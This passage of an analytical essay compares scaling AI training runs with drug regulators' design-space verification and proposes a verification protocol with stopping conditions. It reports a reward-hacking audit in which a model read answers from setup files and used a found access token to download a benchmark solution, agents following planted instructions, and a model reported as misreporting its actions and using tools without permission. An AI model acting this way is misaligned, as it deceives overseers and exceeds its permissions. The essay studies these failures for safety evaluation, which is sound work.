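The agent results are much noisier. The percentages and the published task counts imply that the row on writing malicious code covers 8 tasks and the row on running it covers 13. The flagship's fall from 100% to 75% on writing malicious code therefore reflects two failed tasks. If two equally safe models each attempted the 8 tasks and two of the 16 attempts failed at random, both failures would fall on the same model 47% of the time. The team warns that single tasks move these rates by several points.

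Post-training also differed between sizes, which makes it hard to attribute anything to size alone. The flagship, the 7B and the 3.7B went through reinforcement learning and then fine-tuning on demonstrations. The 32B and 36B models skipped the reinforcement learning. The 0.9B had reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning on demonstrations, and learned instead from the outputs of several teacher models. If a score is flat across all six models, a difference in post-training could have cancelled an effect of size.

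The cleanest comparison is between the 3.7B and 7B models, which had the same pretraining data and nearly the same post-training. The 7B did better on the 20 harmful web tasks, withholding usable help on 13 while the 3.7B did so on 8. It did worse on a second set of 11 browser tasks, with 5 to the 3.7B's 8. Over both sets, the totals are 18 of 31 for the 7B and 16 of 31 for the 3.7B, which is no evidence of a trend with size.

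### Safety that comes from inability

The smallest model, at 0.9B, had the best score on the harmful web tasks, at 90%. It gave no usable help on 18 of the 20 tasks, compared with only 8 for the 3.7B model, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But it was also the least capable of the six models, and *K2-Horizon* suggests that it may have failed to operate the websites. A developer who used it as a proxy would have expected larger models trained with the same recipe to avoid giving harmful help, but this behavior disappeared as soon as the model became competent.

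The same problem affects the comparison between the 32B and the flagship. Across all the malicious tasks, the 32B gave no usable help on 59.1% and the flagship on 58.3%, a difference of two tasks. On the harmless tasks, though, the 32B succeeded only 66.7% of the time and the flagship 86.0%. Suppose that malicious tasks are about as difficult as harmless ones, so that the share on which a model gives usable help equals its willingness times its success rate. Then

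$$\text{willingness} \approx \frac{40.9}{66.7} \approx 61\% \ \text{(32B)}, \qquad \frac{41.7}{86.0} \approx 48\% \ \text{(375B)}$$

By this estimate, the flagship was noticeably more restrained, but its greater ability hid this in the raw score. The assumption behind the estimate is crude, because malicious tasks may be easier or harder than the harmless ones, and some partial help counts as usable even if the task fails. A harmful outcome requires both willingness and ability, which can move in opposite directions as models grow, so a developer who extrapolates the raw score mixes the two together.

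Good behaviour in chat also did not reliably predict good behaviour with tools, even in the same model. The flagship scored 0.976 on refusing harmful chat requests, but as an agent it fully refused only 58.2% of direct malicious requests. When the malicious instructions were planted in a web page or file that it read during a harmless task, it fully refused only 2.5%. The team calls this shallow safety, meaning the model reacts to words that sound like an attack but often misses a harmful action described in neutral terms. All these scores probably overstate safety, because the prompts were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model's answers, as an attacker's could be.

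### An audit at one size

Reward hacking means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The team audited the flagship for this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. The model attempted each task 8 times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. A judge model read the full record of every pass and flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%. If those 24 counted as failures, the flagship's pass rate would be 66.9% instead of 70.2%.

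The flagged passes came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, so they depended heavily on which tasks had something to exploit. In eight cases the agent read the expected answer in the task's setup files. In another, it accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token on the machine, worked out which public benchmark the task came from, and downloaded the solution.

The published audit covers only the flagship, so it doesn't show how reward hacking changes with model size. The team ran the same benchmark on smaller models, and auditing those runs would take little extra work. The 3.7B model passed 39.7% of its attempts, which is about 106 passes at three attempts per task. At the flagship's rate of 4.8%, about five of those passes would be reward hacking, enough to show whether the behaviour is present but far too few to distinguish 4.8% from 3%. A small model could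 probably read an answer out of a setup file, which takes little skill, but it might never complete the chain of steps needed to find the benchmark's public solution. The mix of exploits would therefore probably change with size even if the rate didn't.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found its problem at full size. On 28 September 2026 Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day. (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay.)

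Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks from start to finish.

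OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A more capable model followed within weeks, but OpenAI judged it unfit for release. Alignment scores had fallen from one model to the next.

It is not publicly known whether smaller runs showed the same faults. OpenAI may have seen them in proxy models or early checkpoints and hoped that later training would remove them, it may have looked and found nothing, or it may not have looked. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the company had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. That suggests it knew of the general danger, but doesn't show whether small versions of this model had the faults. It is also not public whether GPT-6.1 Astra was larger than its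 predecessor. If the faults came from a change in post-training, the case has little to do with scale.

Small models might show no deception in tests because they rarely get far enough in a long task to have anything to lie about. Suppose that two models both hide a failed step in 4% of the tasks on which they get that far. A small model that gets that far on 5% of 500 test tasks has 25 opportunities to deceive, and there is a 36% chance that it never does. A large model that gets that far on 70% of them has 350 opportunities and deceives about 14 times. Deception would seem to the developer to appear with scale, although both models had the same tendency to deceive when they had the opportunity.

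Dividing by the number of opportunities corrects the comparison, but the small model still has only 25 opportunities. The developer could raise that to 500 by starting the small model partway through a task, when a step has just failed or the next action needs permission. This would still miss any deception that requires skills the small model lacks.

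## Whether sudden changes with scale invalidate a small-scale design space

If a target model can behave in ways that no proxy model does, a sceptic can argue that small runs are no guide to large ones. In the drug regulators' terms, the argument goes like this:

1. A design space is a claim that every combination of settings in a region gives a product whose critical quality attributes all stay within their limits.
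2. The developer established the region on small models.
3. Some attributes change abruptly at larger sizes.
4. The claim therefore has no support for the target run.

The claim that a small-scale design space holds at larger scale covers all the attributes together, so it isn't enough for most of them to change smoothly. A tablet with the right purity and strength still fails if it doesn't dissolve. Similarly, a model can reach its predicted loss and still fail because it misleads users about what it has done.

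### The premises and the nine cases

| Case | What people carried up | What changed | Did small-scale work give warning? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | A straight-line rule for killing the virus | Live virus survived in some factory batches | No, the harmful levels were too low to measure | Stricter tests and better production |
| Myozyme | A process for making an enzyme | The enzyme tended to carry slightly less sialic acid | No, tests on large batches revealed it | A separate licence, then more chemical and clinical data |
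| µTransfer | A learning rate | The best rate falls as models widen | Yes, if the developer tunes several widths | Rescaling rules for each part of the model |
| Scaling laws | Advice on model size and data | Errors that hurt small models most had tilted the trend | No, the early formulas fitted well | Counting all the compute and tuning every size |
| K2-Horizon | A ranking of data mixes | The team predicted that the ranking would reverse | Only through a fitted forecast | A different mix, which nobody has compared at full size |
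| Hyper-connections | A new link between layers | The loss surged at 27 billion parameters | Not in the loss, though the gain might have shown it | A limit on mixing that holds at any depth |
| Inverse scaling | Scores on particular tasks | Scores fell, and some later recovered | Sometimes, but not of where the trend would turn | Different prompts, on some tasks |
| Emergent abilities | Scores near chance | Scores rose suddenly | For some abilities | Continuous scores, fine-tuning and repeated runs give earlier notice |
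| Safety properties | A limit on poisoned data, and refusals | The percentage limit failed, and harmful help appeared once models could use tools | Partly, but inability hid the risk | A limit stated as a count, and separate tests of ability |

Few developers have a full design space, meaning a whole region of recipes that work. Most find one good recipe and a rule for rescaling it, as the K2-Horizon team did when it trained each model at a single peak learning rate. The random search behind the GPT-3 test of µTransfer comes closer to mapping a design space, but it measured how well models train, not how they behave. A claim about one recipe is easier to transfer to a larger scale than a claim about a whole region, because it doesn't require the neighbouring recipes to work.

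Some of the evidence comes from proof rather than from small models. The repair for hyper-connections rests on a proof that holds at any depth, so the developer only has to check that the program enforces the rule.

Whether a change is sudden matters less than the argument implies. Most of the nine cases involved no sudden change. The best learning rate shifts steadily with scale, and the errors that misled developers in 2020 shrank gradually as models grew. The surge in DeepSeek's loss was abrupt, but a developer could have measured the gain that caused it. A sudden improvement in arithmetic doesn't breach any limit.

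What counts is whether the developer can forecast an attribute accurately enough to know that it will stay within its limit. If an attribute must stay below $q_{\max}$, and the forecast $\hat q$ could be wrong by $u$, the small runs support the recipe when

$$\hat q + u < q_{\max}$$

In the earlier example of an uncertain irreducible loss, two curves that fitted the same small runs predicted losses of 1.955 and 1.938 for a model with 100 billion parameters. Both predictions meet a target of 2.0, but only the second meets a target of 1.95, so the difference matters only for the stricter target. If every proxy model performs at chance on an ability, $u$ may cover the whole range from guessing to a perfect score, and then no useful limit is safe.

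The argument therefore holds for only some attributes. Developers can often forecast loss well enough, and they can forecast stability if they know which internal quantity to track. They have much weaker grounds for forecasting new abilities and the behaviour that depends on them.

### Why proxy runs can't settle the question alone

König and colleagues treat every choice in a recipe as an experiment. The effect $\tau$ of a change $a$ on an outcome $y$ is the average difference between runs with the change and runs without it. A proxy recipe $\psi'$ is a valid stand-in for the target recipe $\psi$ if the effect is the same in both:

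$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$$

If the team's forecasts are right, K2-Horizon's data mixes don't meet this condition, because switching to the instruction-heavy mix helps the small models and hurts the large ones.

The condition is stricter than most decisions require. To choose the better of two mixes, a developer only needs the effect to keep the same sign as scale increases. König and colleagues also allow for effects that change predictably with scale, but they point out that calling a trend a scaling law is usually a claim that it will continue, not evidence that it will.

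The difficulty remains under looser conditions because many curves fit any set of proxy results, including some that follow the trend up to the largest proxy and then leave it. Extra runs at the same sizes give a more precise estimate of the trend but can't rule those curves out. Ruling them out requires larger runs, which is why König and colleagues insist on them.

Taken literally, this would make proxy models useless, since only the target run could confirm a claim about the target run. König and colleagues mention two other grounds for confidence. A theory may explain why a finding should hold, and a field can build a record of which extrapolations tend to work. That record is good for loss after pretraining and much patchier for other outcomes.

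One developer's record of forecasts is too short to prove much. Suppose five forecasts in a row have held across a tenfold increase in compute. A method that fails 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing that record. Pooling many developers' records would help, but only if they also reported the forecasts that failed.

### The drug regulators' answer

EMA and FDA accept that a design space developed in the laboratory may not hold at a different scale. In an answer published in October 2013, they say that confidence in a design space at commercial scale depends on how much development data the company has, what kind it is, and how well the company understands which settings depend on scale. Companies can use relationships between scales to set the limits for the factory, and test those limits with computer simulations.

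Regulators can approve a design space before the company has fully verified it, which means showing at commercial scale that scale-up effects inside the space are under control. The first commercial batches often test only settings near the target, called the normal operating range. Before later running the process in another part of the approved space, the company has to consider whether scale-up effects make that part riskier and, if so, verify it.

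In the made-up blender example from earlier, anything from 150 to 300 turns gives good tablets. The company might verify the factory blender at 12 turns a minute for 18 minutes, or 216 turns. Two years later, to save time, it wants to run at 20 turns a minute for 10 minutes. Those 200 turns are inside the approved space, but nobody has tried that speed in the large machine, where the powder may move differently. So the company would make batches at the new setting and test them more thoroughly than usual.

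A verification protocol could include four things:

- a list of the scale-dependent parameters whose effect on the critical quality attributes the company hasn't verified at commercial scale
- the risks that scaling up might pose to those attributes
- a discussion of whether the company's existing controls can deal with the risks
- any additional controls

The company doesn't have to repeat its small-scale experiments at commercial scale, verify every area of the design space, or find the edge of failure. If it can show that the design space is scale-independent, it doesn't have to do anything further. European regulators want the protocol in the application, while the FDA expects the company to keep its plans at the factory.

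An unexpected result during verification may mean that the design space, the risk assessment or the verification plan was wrong. The company then has to report any changes to the boundaries. If results pass but lie close to an edge of failure found in the laboratory, European regulators also advise the company to consider showing that the process gives consistent results at the new settings. For biological products, they also expect evidence that the quality attributes are comparable before and after the change, which was the point in dispute over Myozyme.

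Section 2.4.4 of ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development Q8(R2)* (2009) requires a company to justify a design space built at small scale. It also allows the company to include dimensionless numbers or scaling models in its description of that space. µP would fit this provision well, because a developer could define the acceptable region as a set of learning rates at one width, together with the rules for converting them to any other width.

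The position has hardly changed since. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) allows a design space to apply to scale-up "when appropriately justified", and doesn't require companies to run their process validation batches at its outer limits. EMA's *Quality by design* is a little stricter. In it, EMA expects companies to repeat the key experiments behind a design space under manufacturing-quality conditions, though it expects most of this to happen in the normal course of moving a process into production.

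### Industry's objection to full-scale verification

Before 2013, regulators in several countries asked companies to verify the boundaries of design spaces with commercial-scale data. In 2012, industry scientists objected that companies can't always make large batches for this purpose, and proposed other ways to check the boundaries. According to *GSK Design Space Verification Lab Pilot Project*, regulators' doubts about extrapolating from laboratory to plant sometimes led to extensive verification at manufacturing scale.

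*Development and Verification of Design Space* (Agasøster and Cook, 2014) describes how one such dispute ended. Agasøster worked for the Norwegian drug regulator and Cook for Pfizer. The drug in their case was an unnamed tablet for advanced kidney cancer. The design space for one step covered the temperature and volume of a liquid that makes the drug crystallise, and within it the crude drug was more than 96% pure. The assessors asked the company to verify its laboratory and pilot results with suitable experiments at full production scale.

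The company responded with a protocol instead of new experiments. It would verify the normal operating range using batches it was already making for clinical trials, stability studies and process validation. If it later moved to an area of higher or unknown risk, it would verify that area at commercial scale. Agasøster and Cook judged the protocol largely consistent with the rules EMA and FDA published the following year. However, the protocol contained little information on specific scale-up risks, and regulators might now want more.

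The regulators had some reason to worry. In a case study in *Empirical Modelling to support Scale up of Primary Pharmaceutical Processes*, the design space based on experiments at both scales was smaller than the one based on laboratory data alone, so adding the larger-scale data excluded some settings that had looked acceptable in the laboratory. According to BioPharm International, one weakness of small-scale models is that they may not reproduce how often, or in what way, a full-scale process fails.

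The compromise avoids most of the cost that industry objected to, but it leaves the boundaries of the design space untested until someone wants to operate near them. This is reasonable for a company that can stay in the middle of its design space for years. An AI developer cannot do this, because its first full-size run also makes the product.

### A verification protocol for a target run

The following invented protocol applies the regulators' four items to a target run with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. It starts with the scale-dependent settings:

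| Setting | Risk at the target size | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and weight decay | The best values move with width and training length | Rescale them together, and check the rule at three or more sizes |
| Number of layers | Small faults multiply from layer to layer | Train a narrow model with the target's full depth, and measure the gain |
| Data mix | Scarce data repeats more often in a long run, and mixes may change places | Shrink each dataset in proportion, and compare the two best mixes on an intermediate model |
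| Limit on suspect documents | A percentage allows more of them as the dataset grows | State the limit as a count |
| Further training after pretraining | Differences between sizes may have nothing to do with size | Use the same stages on every model |

Next come the intermediate sizes. Each run takes ten times as much compute as the one before, with the same number of tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the target's compute |
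|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 150 billion | $3.6\times10^{21}$ | 0.01% |
| 12.6 billion | 474 billion | $3.6\times10^{22}$ | 0.1% |
| 40 billion | 1.5 trillion | $3.6\times10^{23}$ | 1% |
| 126 billion | 4.7 trillion | $3.6\times10^{24}$ | 10% |
| 400 billion (target) | 15 trillion | $3.6\times10^{25}$ | 100% |

Before each run, the developer writes down a forecast for every attribute on the list, using only the smaller models. The differences between forecasts and results then give an estimate of $u$ for each attribute. If the developer couldn't forecast an attribute from 12.6 to 40 billion parameters, or from 40 to 126 billion, they shouldn't trust a forecast of it at 400 billion.

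The four intermediate runs together use 11% of the target run's compute. If the target run takes nine months, they would take about a month on the same chips. At the three companies whose final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending, a similar set of runs would have increased total R&D compute spending by roughly 1% to 2.5%. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money, because the developer can't finalize the recipe until the 126-billion-parameter model has finished training.

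During the target run, the developer tests checkpoints saved after 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of training. An unfinished model is a poor stand-in for a finished one, partly because its learning rate is still high. The developer should therefore copy each checkpoint, lower the learning rate, put the copy through a short version of the later training stages, and test the result while the original run continues.

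Finally, the protocol needs stopping conditions, which the developer sets before the run so that money already spent doesn't influence them. The figures here are only examples:

- **Instability.** The largest attention score passes half the level at which small runs of the same recipe diverged, or the total gain between layers passes 2. The developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and changes the settings.
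- **Loss.** The loss misses its forecast by more than the largest miss in the intermediate runs. The developer pauses to look for a fault.
- **Dishonesty.** The tests can't rule out that the model gives a false account of its actions more than 1% of the time. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the model has to give about 300 honest accounts in a row in situations where it could have lied. Until then, nobody connects it to real tools.
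- **Dangerous abilities.** The model can do something harmful for which the developer has no safeguards ready. Training stops until the safeguards exist.
- **Surprises.** A tester finds harmful behaviour that isn't on the list. The developer adds it, then goes back and tests the intermediate models for it.

Re-examining the intermediate models would show whether they contained early signs of the surprise, which is useful to know before the next target run.

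This protocol would probably have exposed the instability in hyper-connections, because it requires a full-depth model and measures the gain directly. It would be worse at detecting an ability that appears only in the last tenfold increase in scale. Fine-tuning small models has predicted sudden gains only up to about a fourfold increase in compute. The checkpoints reduce the largest untested step from tenfold to twofold, but by the time one of them reveals a problem, the developer has already used much of the run's compute.

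### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug company verifies its design space over years of production, and each new batch can test another part of it. But a target run tests one recipe once, so even a successful run leaves the neighbouring recipes untested. The next model will probably be larger still, and drug regulators would treat that change of scale as a new question. In the kidney-cancer case, the assessors ruled that the verification protocol didn't cover changes of scale or equipment, which needed a separate filing.

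AI developers have an advantage here because they can study the finished target model for as long as they like before releasing it, and can train it further or shelve it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A bad recipe then wastes money but doesn't harm the public, unless the model does harm during training or internal use. But testing a finished model can't fully replace a sound process. ICH warns that "quality cannot be tested into products", and both a contaminated vaccine and a model with a backdoor can pass their tests.

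Specifications are a harder problem. Before a drug goes on sale, the company and the regulator agree on limits for properties such as purity and on how to measure them. Nobody has agreed on how often a model may misreport its actions, or on which tasks to measure this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standards, but another company might have released a similar model. Without an agreed limit on misreporting, "inside the design space" has no definite meaning for that attribute, however good the forecast is.

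Verification also covers only the attributes on the list. The makers of Myozyme didn't know how much sialic acid mattered, but chemists knew it was there and could measure it. A large model may have a new ability that nobody has thought to measure. ICH lets companies revise the list as they learn more, which works when they learn from early batches and sell later ones. The developer of a target run has only one model in which to find the missing attribute, so open-ended testing matters more than it does for a tablet.

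These differences make the regulators' approach less reassuring, but the sceptic's conclusion still does not follow. The developer can make well-supported claims about loss and stability, and can say which claims about behaviour have to wait for the target model.

### What AI rules and company policies require

The European Union comes closest to an official answer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act and says it was released on 10 July 2025. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The invented target run would exceed that threshold, and the largest intermediate run would reach about a third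 of it.

Developers who sign the code agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves. The code suggests training compute as one possible trigger but doesn't prescribe an amount. Before putting the model on the market, developers must fully assess its risks, with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. A forecast from smaller models can't replace this assessment.

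Developers must still consider what they know about similar models, and they needn't repeat earlier assessments of the same model that remain appropriate. Some duties are lighter for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed a full assessment, and the developer must know its design and behaviour well. This could save a developer some work on a modest variant of a tested model, but it seems poorly suited to a target run meant to produce a model far more capable than any before it.

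The code also has a version of the test $\hat q + u < q_{\max}$. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the past accuracy of similar assessments. But they define the risk levels themselves, so two companies could apply the same margin to different limits.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing of a new model if its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would bring. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered the tests, and a designated officer could order them at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, so the company accepted evidence from an earlier model as long as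 the new one had not changed too much.

The threshold depended on test results rather than raw compute, so a sudden gain in a tested area could have triggered a full assessment even after a small increase in compute. A new ability outside those areas might have gone unexamined until the six months ended.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets no such multiple for when to report risks. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by a misaligned model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This is more flexible than a fourfold rule and harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic says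 it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.
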